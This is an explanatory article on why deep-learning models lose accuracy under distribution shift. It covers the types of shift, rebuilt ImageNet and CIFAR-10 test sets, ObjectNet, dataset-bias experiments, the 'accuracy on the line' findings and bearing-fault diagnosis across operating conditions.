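# Why deep-learning models lose accuracy under distribution shift, and what limits transfer between tasks

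## Training data, new data and three ways they can differ

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Deep-learning models, which are neural networks with many layers of adjustable numbers, often become less accurate when such a shift occurs. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009), an early book on the subject, describes a hypothetical spam filter that took a few years to develop and may no longer be usable, because spam may have changed in the meantime. A related subject is transfer, which means using what a network learned from one task on another.

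### How training works and what it assumes

Take a network that sorts vibration records from industrial machines into "healthy" and "faulty". Each record is an input, x, and the correct answer for it is its label, y. The network passes x through a series of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights and applies a simple nonlinear function, and the last layer gives a probability for each label. A loss function L then converts the prediction into a penalty, which is small if the correct label got a high probability and large if it did not. Training starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them, over many passes through the examples, in whatever direction lowers the average penalty

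(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f is the network and n is the number of training examples. The name for this is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM.

An engineer wants the detector to have a low average loss over all the records it will ever receive, but nobody has all those records to compute that average. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) sets out the assumption that connects it to the average loss on the training set, which is that the training examples and the later ones are independent draws from one distribution. Under this assumption, and given enough examples, a low average loss on the training set goes with a low average loss on new data.

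The training average is still a little too optimistic, because training chose the weights to suit those examples. Engineers hold back some labelled examples as a test set and measure the error on those. This estimate also assumes that new data come from the same distribution. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that it is no longer valid if the new data come from somewhere else. Kouw (2018) writes in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* that only an unbiased sample of a distribution leads to accurate predictions on new samples from it.

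The source is the distribution that the training data comes from, and the target is the distribution of the data the model is used on. In-distribution accuracy is measured on new examples from the source, and out-of-distribution accuracy on examples from a different distribution. A domain is a setting that produces one kind of data, such as one hospital, one camera or one machine at one load.

All of a network's layers except the last turn the raw input into a list of internal features, called the representation. The last layer weighs these features to make the prediction. For a vibration record, the features might respond to energy at certain frequencies or to regularly spaced impacts. Learning a good representation takes a lot of data, so developers often train the network first on a large, broad collection (pretraining) and then on the smaller dataset they care about (fine-tuning). Pretraining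 widens the source but does not make it identical to the target. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the pretraining data as a weighted mixture of many distributions, and the distribution in use as another that need not match the mixture.

### Overfitting and changes of task

Suppose the fault detector errs on 1% of its training records, 3.8% of held-out records from the same plant and 18.2% of records from a second plant. The gap between 1% and 3.8% is due to overfitting, because the weights fit peculiarities of the training records that new records from the same plant don't share. The gap between 3.8% and 18.2% comes from the shift. Zhao writes the target error as the source error plus a term for the change in distribution. Classical learning theory omits that term because it compares training error with source error. More records from the first plant will reduce overfitting,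 but they will reduce error at the second plant only to the extent that they include the kind of record the second plant produces.

The task can also change. The detector chooses between "healthy" and "faulty". If the plant's operators want to know which part is failing, or how many hours the machine has left, they need new labels or a new kind of output, however accurate the detector is at its original task. Tamang and colleagues define a domain by its inputs and their distribution, and a task by its labels and the function that predicts them. Their survey still counts unseen classes as a shift, as when a classifier of cats and dogs receives a picture of a fox. Neither available label is right for the fox, so it is clearer to treat this case as a change of task. The literature does not always distinguish changes of domain from changes of task, and *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) criticizes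 the confusion of domain adaptation, which adjusts a model to a new distribution, with transfer learning, which carries knowledge from one task to another.

### Definitions

Write P(x, y) for the joint distribution, that is, how often each combination of input and label occurs. It factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y).

The joint distribution of inputs and labels can be factored into the probability of an input and the probability of each label given that input, or into the probability of a label and the probability of each input given that label. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define a shift as any difference between the joint distributions in training and in use. The main types of shift differ in which factor changes.

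- **Covariate shift:** P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. The inputs occur with new frequencies, and the correct label for a given input is what it was.
- **Label shift:** P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. The classes occur with new frequencies, and the inputs within each class look as they did.
- **Concept shift:** the rule that links inputs to labels changes, so that the same input calls for a different label.

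A common shorthand for concept shift, "P(y | x) changes", is slightly too broad. By Bayes' rule, P(y | x) is proportional to P(x | y) P(y), so a change in class frequencies alone also changes P(y | x), even though the classes keep their meaning. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) therefore requires both P(y | x) and P(x | y) to change under concept shift. The table follows this scheme, with looser entries where other definitions differ.

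| | P(x) | P(y) | P(x given y) | P(y given x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | changes | may change | usually changes | same |
| Label shift | changes | changes | same | usually changes |
| Concept shift | may stay the same | may change | changes | changes |

Terms and definitions vary between papers. Label shift is also called prior probability shift, target shift and global drift, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues found one paper that defined covariate shift by a change in P(y | x), which most authors hold fixed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues also tie the definitions to cause and effect. They use covariate shift for problems where the input determines the label, such as card fraud, where the customer's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. They use label shift for problems where the label produces the input. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*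 (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses medical diagnosis as its motivating case. Diseases cause symptoms, so a disease can become more common without its symptoms changing. The equations don't require a causal explanation, but one is often the best reason to believe that a factor has not changed.

### One fault detector, three shifts

**Label shift.** Engineers train the detector on records, half from faulty machines and half from healthy ones. It flags 95% of the faulty records (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the healthy ones (its specificity). A plant then installs it where only 1% of records come from faulty machines. Both percentages hold because the plant's faulty and healthy machines vibrate like those in the training data. Out of 10,000 records, the detector correctly flags 95 of the 100 faulty ones and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 healthy ones.

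Accuracy is still 95%, but only 95 of the 590 alarms (about 16%) are real, compared with 95% on the balanced test set. A maintenance crew would soon start ignoring the alarms. Accuracy is a poor measure here, since a device that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate at this plant. The remedy is to correct for the new class frequencies, if they are known or can be estimated.

**Covariate shift.** Now let the load on the machine vary, and let the input include it. The detector errs on 2% of records at low load and on 20% at high load, as one might expect if 90% of the training records came from low load. On a test set with that same mix the error is

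0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%.

At a plant that runs at high load nine-tenths of the time it is

0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.2%.

The correct label for each record is unchanged, and the detector is as accurate at each load as before. But the test set contained the two loads in the source's proportions, which differ from this plant's.

Covariate shift therefore does no harm if the model of the label given the input is correct everywhere, as Storkey points out in the opening chapter of the book edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. The loss comes from regions of input where the model fits poorly, and the worst of these are regions the source never covered. If the engineers had recorded nothing at high load, the test error would have been 2%, and the training data would not have constrained the labels at high load. Zhao gives a short proof using two possible targets that agree wherever the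 source has data and assign opposite labels elsewhere. A learner with only source data produces the same predictor for both targets, so it cannot be right about the uncovered region in both.

**Concept shift** is a change in the rule that links measurements to labels. A healthy large compressor may vibrate at a level that would mean a damaged bearing on a small pump, so a detector trained on pumps wrongly flags the compressor. Reweighting the loads or the classes does not help, because the rule is different for the two machines. Concept shift can also come from redefining a label. González and colleagues give the example of a change in the threshold above which a measurement counts as positive. If a plant lowers its threshold for "faulty", some records that counted as healthy become faulty, even though no machine has changed.

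Whether a shift counts as concept shift depends partly on what the input contains. If x includes the machine's type, "this level is normal on a compressor" becomes a rule that holds in both the source and the target. The two then differ in how often compressors occur, which is covariate shift, and an extreme case of it if the source had no compressors. Recording more about the setting can therefore turn a contradiction between two datasets into missing data in one of them, which is easier to fix.

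The size of a distribution shift poorly predicts how much accuracy a model loses. Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, measured both exactly in an artificial setting. They trained a generative model for each of three classes of animal face (cat, dog and wild animal) and used the models' output as the entire data distribution, which let them calculate how far any altered distribution lay from the original. Skewing the class frequencies, in the most extreme case to 70/20/10, left accuracy between 97.4% and 97.7%. Adding random noise to the images moved the distribution a comparable distance but cut accuracy to about 77%. Across all their tests, distance explained about 4% of the variation in accuracy loss.

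The three classes in that world overlap so little that the best possible classifier would misclassify only 0.23% of images, so changing the class frequencies leaves little room for new errors. Accuracy was also the one figure that stayed flat for the fault detector while most of its alarms became false. The experiment is good evidence that the kind of shift matters more than its size, but weaker evidence that label shift is harmless.

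### Mixed shifts, and what unlabelled data cannot settle

A real move to another plant would bring rarer faults, heavier loads and unfamiliar machines all at once, as later sections show for machine monitoring. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set combined shifts aside in 2012 because they considered them rarer than the pure types and too hard to solve. Combined shifts are hard to handle, but it is doubtful that they are rare, since ordinary events produce them. González and colleagues describe a system that tracks opinion about a politician on Twitter. In 2017 Twitter doubled the permitted length of a tweet, which changed the inputs, and opinions of politicians change over time, which changes the class frequencies.

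A coarse label can also cover a mixture. Suppose "faulty" includes both worn bearings and unbalanced shafts, and only worn bearings become more common at the new plant. The share of faulty records rises, as in label shift. But worn bearings now make up more of the faulty records, so P(x | faulty) changes too, and label shift requires it to stay the same. The shift would have met that requirement if each fault had its own label. González and colleagues report the same structure in plankton counts, where biologists group many species into a few broad classes.

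A single change can fit the definitions of both label shift and covariate shift. If healthy and faulty records never overlapped, every input would have one certain label, and a change in class frequencies would leave both P(x | y) and P(y | x) unchanged. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, calls such cases degenerate and notes that the label-shift assumption is often easier to work with in them, because labels are much simpler than inputs.

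Labels from the new plant would show which shift has occurred, but somebody has to open up machines to get them, so usually only unlabelled records are available. To see how much we can learn from them, suppose the input is only whether a record is loud or quiet, and the detector flags the loud ones. The new plant supplies 10,000 unlabelled records, of which 590 are loud.

- If the shift is a label shift, then 1% of the records are faulty and 95 of the alarms are real, as calculated above.
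- If it is a covariate shift, a loud record is faulty as often as it was in the source, which is 95% of the time. About 560 of the alarms are real, and roughly 10% of all records are faulty.
- If it is a concept shift, and some of this plant's machines are simply louder by design, perhaps none of the alarms is real.

All three accounts fit the same 10,000 records perfectly. Garg and colleagues construct a similar example with two overlapping bell curves, in which the error rate can differ between the covariate-shift and label-shift readings. They show more generally that labelled source data and unlabelled target data are enough to calculate an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if some assumption about the shift fully determines P(y | x) in the target. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) also concludes that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot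 distinguish label shift from covariate shift.

Concept shift is the worst case because it can change the correct labels without changing the inputs. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives an example in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped while the pictures stay the same. Without labels for the new data, the swap is undetectable, yet a model that used to classify every picture correctly now gets them all wrong. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives a more realistic example, in which either of two features is enough to classify the source data but only one works on the target data. Because the possible targets differ only in their labels, no amount of labelled source data and unlabelled target data is enough to determine which feature to keep.

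Collecting more unlabelled inputs does not solve this problem. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, study classifiers that may return several candidate labels when unsure. They assume an unlimited supply of unlabelled target inputs and construct two targets with identical inputs. Only one of the targets assigns a certain class to a particular region of those inputs. A method without target labels can be safe in both targets only by returning more candidates than it needs in one of them.

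Han and colleagues note that this does not rule out guarantees when some assumption links source and target. An engineer can make such an assumption if they know that the second plant uses the same model of pump, mounted the same way. They could not have got this assumption from the vibration records.

### Datasets that build in a shift

Some shifts exist before a model is deployed because the people who prepare a dataset change its distribution, usually for good reasons. At a fault rate of 1%, a set of 10,000 records contains only 100 faults, so engineers collect extra faulty records until the classes balance, which creates the label shift worked out above. Moreno-Torres and colleagues also mention the opposite bias, in which one class appears less often in the data than in reality because it is expensive to sample.

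Cleaning a dataset removes hard cases. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a handwriting dataset whose makers throw out illegible characters. Some characters are more likely than others to be illegible, so the cleaned set under-represents those characters as well as being easier to read than real handwriting. Similarly, if engineers centre every vibration record on the impact, the network gets no examples with the impact at the edge, where it will often fall in a continuous recording. A test bench that holds speed, load and temperature fixed gives clean comparisons between healthy and faulty parts, but covers only one operating condition.

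A test set split off from the same collection as the training data has been prepared in the same way, so it cannot reveal how that collection differs from new data. The chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in *Dive into Deep Learning* describes people developing a test for a disease who had gathered their healthy and sick subjects separately. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly, but the groups differed in age, hormone levels, physical activity, diet and alcohol consumption, all unrelated to the disease. Real patients were unlikely to differ in the same way. Holding back a tenth of the samples as a test set would still have produced a near-perfect score.

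## Accuracy on a fresh test set of the same kind

The mildest change of data is a new test set collected by the same method as the old one. For about a decade, two standard tests of image recognition were CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers tuned one model after another against the same test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for each collection and ran existing models on it.

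### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10's pictures came from a larger collection called Tiny Images, and students were paid to label them. Recht and colleagues drew 2,000 new pictures from Tiny Images, matched CIFAR-10's search keywords within each class, and followed the original labelling instructions.

For the new ImageNet test set, Recht and colleagues again took images from the photo site Flickr, uploaded in a similar period to the originals. They showed the candidates in grids of 48 to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, who selected the images that belonged to a given class. Some of the original test images appeared in the same grids, and at least ten workers judged each image. The share of workers who select an image is its selection frequency. Recht and colleagues then sampled ten new images per class, 10,000 in all, so that their selection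 frequencies matched those of the originals.

Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

| Test set | Model | Original test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best network | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet | Best network | 82.9% | 72.2% |
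| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% |

The ranking of the models hardly changed. A straight line predicts the new accuracy well from the old one, both in per cent:

CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

Both slopes are above one, so each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old test set went with a gain of more than one point on the new one. Recht and colleagues interpret this to mean that better models are more robust. The best CIFAR-10 network did lose the fewest points, but in relative terms its error rate grew more than the random-features model's error rate, nearly tripling from 1.6% to 4.5% while the other less than doubled.

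### Tuning, chance or harder images

Chance cannot explain drops of this size. With 10,000 images, the 95% confidence interval for a model's accuracy extends at most one percentage point either way.

Tuning was usually suspected of causing the drop in accuracy. Developers try many settings and keep whichever scores best on the test set, so the score becomes too optimistic even if nobody trains on the test images. Later models lost less accuracy on new images than earlier ones, although they had been through more rounds of tuning and should therefore have lost more. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning might still have contributed a roughly constant amount to every model's drop, which their comparison could not detect.

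The remaining possible explanation is the images themselves. Recht and colleagues built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidate Flickr images, changing only the rule for selecting them.

| Rule for choosing images | Mean selection frequency | Mean change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

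Although the labels were correct in all three sets, average accuracy varied by about 14 points depending on the rule used to select images. However, the matched images had a mean selection frequency slightly above the originals' 0.71, so by that measure they were no harder, and the drop of nearly 12 points remained unexplained.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of the accuracy drop to the matching step. Ten workers give only a noisy estimate of how clear an image is. Most raw Flickr candidates are poor examples of their class, so a candidate that eight out of ten workers picked probably has a true selection frequency below 80%. Original ImageNet images had already passed one round of selection, so for them the same score is more likely to be an underestimate. Matching old and new images on these noisy scores therefore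 pairs clearer old images with less clear new ones.

Engstrom and colleagues work this out for the simple case where the true frequencies follow beta distributions, a standard family for values between 0 and 1. With n workers per image, and α and β describing the candidate pool, the new test set is a mixture in which a share n/(n + α + β) has the intended distribution and the rest is distributed like the unfiltered pool. For ten workers and α = β = 2, the unfiltered share is 4/14, or about 29%.

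Engstrom and colleagues then showed both sets of images to 40 new workers each. The mean selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new images were less clear after all. After correcting for this, they estimate that 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point gap remain unexplained. The correction also lowers the slope of the ImageNet line from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09, which removes the evidence that better ImageNet models were more robust.

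The models did misclassify those photographs, but the correction changes the diagnosis from failure on equivalent images to a covariate shift in which unclear images became more common. The remaining gap could still be partly due to tuning. It could also come from changing standards among annotators, since two generations of workers had approved the original images and only one had approved the new ones. The explanation is specific to ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found that people did about as well on the new images that were hardest for the models as on the original images.

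### Objects in unusual positions

People who post photographs on Flickr choose their subjects and angles, so a collection built from Flickr mostly shows chairs upright and in their usual rooms. To avoid this bias, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, paid workers to photograph household objects at home, with instructions on a phone display for where and how to place each one. The researchers randomly chose among four kinds of room, three camera angles and 50 rotations. Workers never saw an example picture of the object, because it might have steered them towards a particular kind of chair, for instance.

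ObjectNet contains 50,000 photographs that passed checks, out of an initial 95,824. They cover 313 classes, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet. The dataset is only for testing, so its makers forbid training on it and put a one-pixel red border around every image so that others can find copies that leak into training data.

The shift from ImageNet to ObjectNet is also a covariate shift, because a chair lying on its back in a bathroom is still a chair, but ImageNet seldom contains such images. The performance of six ImageNet-trained networks from 2012 to 2018 dropped by 40–45% on the classes the two datasets share, far more than on the rebuilt ImageNet test set. Networks that were better on ImageNet were also better on ObjectNet, but the gap stayed large.

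*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, criticizes Barbu and colleagues for giving the networks whole scenes containing several objects. ImageNet photographs often show one object close up, so clutter and small objects may account for part of the drop. Barbu and colleagues describe their objects as largely centred and seldom hidden, but they did not control for clutter or size, so their results don't show that background, rotation and viewpoint caused the full 40–45% drop. The scores also predate CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned web images, and its successors, which did much better on ObjectNet.

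### Naming the dataset

Another way to look for differences between datasets is to train a classifier to predict which dataset an image came from. If two datasets were samples from the same distribution, no classifier could do better than chance on new images.

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a simple linear classifier to identify which of 12 datasets an image came from, and it was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. Even on cropped pictures of cars from five datasets it reached 61%, against 20% for guessing, because one dataset had many side views and another had many racing cars. The differences also affected recognition. For classifiers trained to find images containing cars, average precision fell from a mean of 53.4% on their own dataset to 27.5% on the others.

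Researchers later built much larger and more varied collections from the web. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three of them, YFCC, CC and DataComp. A network trained on a million images from each identified the source of new images with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. As a control, Liu and He split YFCC into three random parts and trained a network to tell them apart. It could memorise small training sets, but its accuracy on new images stayed at chance.

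Liu and He blurred the images, added noise and changed the colours, and the network's accuracy stayed between 75% and 81%. They concluded that it used more than technical traces to tell which collection an image came from. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, point to a trace that those treatments don't remove. The three collections contain images of different sizes, and resizing them to a common size leaves faint patterns. When Saleknia and Sabokrou gave their trained networks meaningless textures 100 pixels wide, the networks assigned 75–83% of them to DataComp, where small images are common. Networks trained only on the distortions from resizing, with the picture itself subtracted, reached 88–89% accuracy, higher than networks trained on the pictures.

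To measure differences in content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou clustered the images into three groups using features from DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels. The groups matched the datasets for only 47% of images. This figure probably understates the difference in content, since clustering finds the largest divisions among images and can miss smaller ones. The correctly grouped images had recognisable themes: people and indoor scenes in CC, products and logos in DataComp, and landscapes and streets in YFCC.

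Saleknia and Sabokrou show that an 84.7% score is poor evidence that web collections depict different things. For a model moving between collections, a trace of resizing is still a difference between source and target, though not necessarily a harmful one. Liu and He tested the harm more directly by pretraining a network on each of six collections without labels. On every collection, the network pretrained on it had the lowest loss. A network pretrained on a mixture of all six, with the same total number of images, had the lowest average loss.

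### Effective robustness and the accuracy line

Accuracy on the old test set predicts accuracy on the new one so well that a high score on shifted data may only reflect a model that is better everywhere. Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy predicted from its in-distribution score. For a model with 80% accuracy on the original ImageNet test set, the line fitted by Recht and colleagues predicts 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% on the new one. If the model scores 72%, its effective robustness is 3.4 points, even though its accuracy fell by 8 points.

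Some methods that might be expected to help add nothing by this measure. Recht and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to cause errors, and it fell almost exactly on the line.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) asked how widely such lines occur. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its in-distribution accuracy. They used the probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. R² measures how well a line fits the points and equals 1 if every model lies on the line.

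| Source | Shifted test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Two rebuilt test sets | 0.995 and 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same classes from other collections | 0.991 and 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | Rebuilt test set | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Rendered objects (estimating pose) | New lighting and textures | 0.975 |
| Wildlife cameras | New locations, pretrained models | 0.881 |
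| Wildlife cameras | New locations, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |

More training data from the source distribution, longer training and different settings all moved CIFAR-10 models along the same line. Classical theory only bounds the difference between the two accuracies by a distance between the two distributions. This bound allows a wide range of accuracies, so it does not predict that models will fall on a line.

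Recht and colleagues had already given a simple model that produces a straight line. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ, normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², and a classifier with skill s gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaged over all images, its accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

Converting accuracy to the probit scale removes the outer Φ and leaves a linear function of skill, s. Because s is the same for both test sets, plotting probit accuracy on the new set against probit accuracy on the old set gives a straight line with slope √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1), where 1 denotes the old set and 2 the new one. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, the slope is 1 and every classifier drops by the same amount on the probit scale.

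The CIFAR-10 results come close to this. On the probit scale, all seven models in the main results of Recht and colleagues, from the weakest to the strongest, drop by between 0.42 and 0.47. A uniform increase in difficulty is therefore enough to produce the slope of 1.69 in ordinary percentages, and the better models need not have been any more robust. The results are still evidence against tuning as the cause of the drop, because heavily tuned models should have dropped by more.

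The linear trend is weak or absent for some shifts. In Camelyon17, models must spot tumours in tissue images, and the test images come from a hospital that supplied no training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10, notably random pixel noise, also gave irregular results, although fog did not. Camelyon17, the satellite images and the wildlife photographs all come from WILDS, a benchmark of real-world shifts, so a developer can't assume that the trend will hold even within one benchmark.

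For wildlife-camera images, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch, but for satellite images both followed the same line.

Other statistics measured on the source data are no more reliable for predicting accuracy on shifted data. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) computed many such statistics for CIFAR-10 networks, including how sharply the loss rises when the weights change slightly. Statistics that predicted the gap between training and ordinary test accuracy did not reliably predict the gap on corrupted images.

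### When the line slopes down

Under some conditions, the models that do best on the source do worst on the target. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) labelled handwritten digits by whether they were below five and coloured them so that colour partly predicted the label. They then made some training labels wrong and trained networks until the networks fitted every training label. The target test set had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Source and target accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but target accuracy fell as source accuracy rose when many were.

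They also trained more than 400 networks on satellite images, where geographic region partly predicted the label. In some runs they corrupted labels with probability 0.5, and the networks that fitted all these labels showed the same reversal. The reversal disappeared with clean labels, or when training ended before the networks had fitted all the wrong labels, although the positive relation was weaker in the second case.

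To fit a wrong label, a network has to rely on irrelevant details that set that example apart. Sanyal and colleagues prove what this can cost for a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero. Let k be the number of irrelevant features with non-zero weights, whose sizes lie between τ and M. The shift changes only irrelevant features. It has spread σ, and on average it pushes against the weights with strength γ. Let C be the largest total for any source example, and suppose C is at most kτγ. Then an example that the classifier correctly called positive becomes an error with probability at least

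1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²).

The bound approaches 1 as k grows. When the rate of wrong labels is fixed, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels for the model to fit. As a result, more data raised source accuracy but lowered target accuracy in simulations by Sanyal and colleagues.

Corrupting labels with probability 0.5 is extreme, and in these experiments a misleading correlation without wrong labels was not enough to reverse the line. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) also reports an experiment on coloured digits in which more data helped. Ordinary training reached 69% accuracy on shifted data with 500 examples and 90% with 2,000, and its gap to a reference model that used grey images shrank from 13 points to 3.

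The reversals still affect how to read the straight lines. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the source but not in the target, so a test set can expose reliance on one only if the feature stops working there. A model that gained source accuracy from the shortcut would then lose target accuracy, which pulls the line down. A tight rising line across many ordinary models suggests that whatever helped them on the source mostly helped on the target too, so such a benchmark is a weak test for shortcuts. For example, the rebuilt ImageNet test set came from the same website by the same procedure, so it probably kept most of the original's typical backgrounds and poses.

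*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* similarly distinguishes benchmarks where one simple cue changes strongly from those where the changes are subtler and spread over many features. The first group includes coloured digits and Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds. The second includes collections like those of DomainBed, a suite for testing models on unseen domains.

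Newer models can show a trade-off as well. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes fine-tuning two models that take images and text, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on mixtures of ordinary examples and examples with misleading cues. As the share of misleading examples rose, both models became more accurate on kinds of misleading cue absent from the fine-tuning data but less accurate on ordinary examples.

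## Changes of sensor, site and operating conditions

The test sets described so far differ mainly in which pictures people took or selected. Moving a model to another sensor, site or machine changes the measurements, even if the object is the same. A camera that responds more strongly to red light returns larger red values for the same scene, and a higher ISO setting, which amplifies a weak signal, adds random noise. Distance and zoom determine how many pixels an object covers. Laboratories stain tissue before they photograph it, and a stronger stain darkens every cell. In vibration monitoring, a sensor further from the bearing usually records weaker impacts, and the sampling rate determines how many numbers represent one second of vibration.

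### How shaft speed changes the signs of a fault

In a ball bearing, balls roll between an inner ring that turns with the shaft and a fixed outer ring. If either ring has a pit, each ball that rolls over it causes a small impact, so the impacts repeat at a regular rate.

Suppose the shaft turns f times a second and the bearing has n balls of diameter d, whose centres lie on a circle of diameter D. Each ball touches the moving inner ring on one side and the stationary outer ring on the other. If it rolls without slipping, its centre moves at half the speed of the inner ring's surface, and the balls circle the bearing (f/2)(1 − d/D) times a second. A pit in the outer ring therefore causes

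(nf/2)(1 − d/D)

impacts a second. The inner ring turns faster than the balls circle, and they pass a pit in it at n times the difference, which is

(nf/2)(1 + d/D).

These formulas apply when the balls press straight outwards. For a bearing with nine balls and d/D = 0.2, they give the following rates.

| Shaft speed | Pit in outer ring | Pit in inner ring |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 turns a minute | 108 impacts a second | 162 impacts a second |
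| 1,200 turns a minute | 72 impacts a second | 108 impacts a second |

A network trained only at the higher speed could learn that 108 impacts a second indicate a damaged outer ring, but at the lower speed a damaged inner ring produces the same rate. If the impact rate is the detector's only input, this is concept shift. Adding the shaft speed to the input turns it into covariate shift, as adding the machine's type did for the pump and the compressor. The network then needs examples from several speeds.

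Changing the sampling rate can have the same effect. Impacts at 108 a second are 111 samples apart in a recording with 12,000 samples a second, and 389 apart in one with 42,000. A network that reads raw samples has no other measure of time, so faster sampling changes its input in much the same way as slowing the machine. Engineers can resample all recordings to one rate, but a recording with 12,000 samples a second contains no frequencies above 6,000 Hz, and resampling cannot restore them.

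### New operating conditions and new bearings

Most published tests of networks that diagnose bearing faults use public datasets from test benches. For the Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) dataset, experimenters made small pits in bearings and ran a motor at four loads. The Paderborn University dataset includes bearings that wore out in accelerated lifetime tests, and its recordings cover four combinations of speed, torque and radial force. Researchers often train a network on some of these conditions and test it on another, with the same bearings in both sets. Each bearing has its own vibration pattern, so a network can score well by matching that pattern to the bearing's label from training.

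Earlier studies found that accuracy fell from nearly 100% to around 40–60% on new bearings. But holding bearings back for testing also left fewer for training, which alone could have lowered accuracy. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, avoided this problem by training each network once and changing only the test records. They report AUROC, the probability that a network ranks a random record with a given fault above a random record without it. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking 100%, however rare the fault is. One version of the network received the raw signal, and another received the envelope spectrum, which shows how often bursts of vibration repeat.

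| Test records | CWRU, raw signal | Paderborn, raw signal | Paderborn, envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused parts of the training recordings | 100% | 98.6% | 100% |
| New recordings, same bearings and conditions | not tested | 98.6% | 100% |
| Same bearings, new condition | 100% | 86.9% | 87.8% |
| New bearings | 63.2% | 54.3% | 77.0% |

The Paderborn network that scored 98.6% with the raw signal was barely better than guessing on new bearings, a failure that splitting recordings between training and test had concealed. Its accuracy fell by about 12 points under the new operating condition and by a further 33 with new bearings. On CWRU, a new load did not reduce accuracy, perhaps because CWRU's conditions differ only in motor load, while Paderborn's also differ in speed.

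The CWRU comparison cannot separate the effect of a new bearing from that of a new fault size, because the new bearings also had pits of a different size. It also leaves out healthy bearings. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (2024) points out that the dataset has only one healthy configuration, so any split of the healthy records puts the same bearings in both training and test sets.

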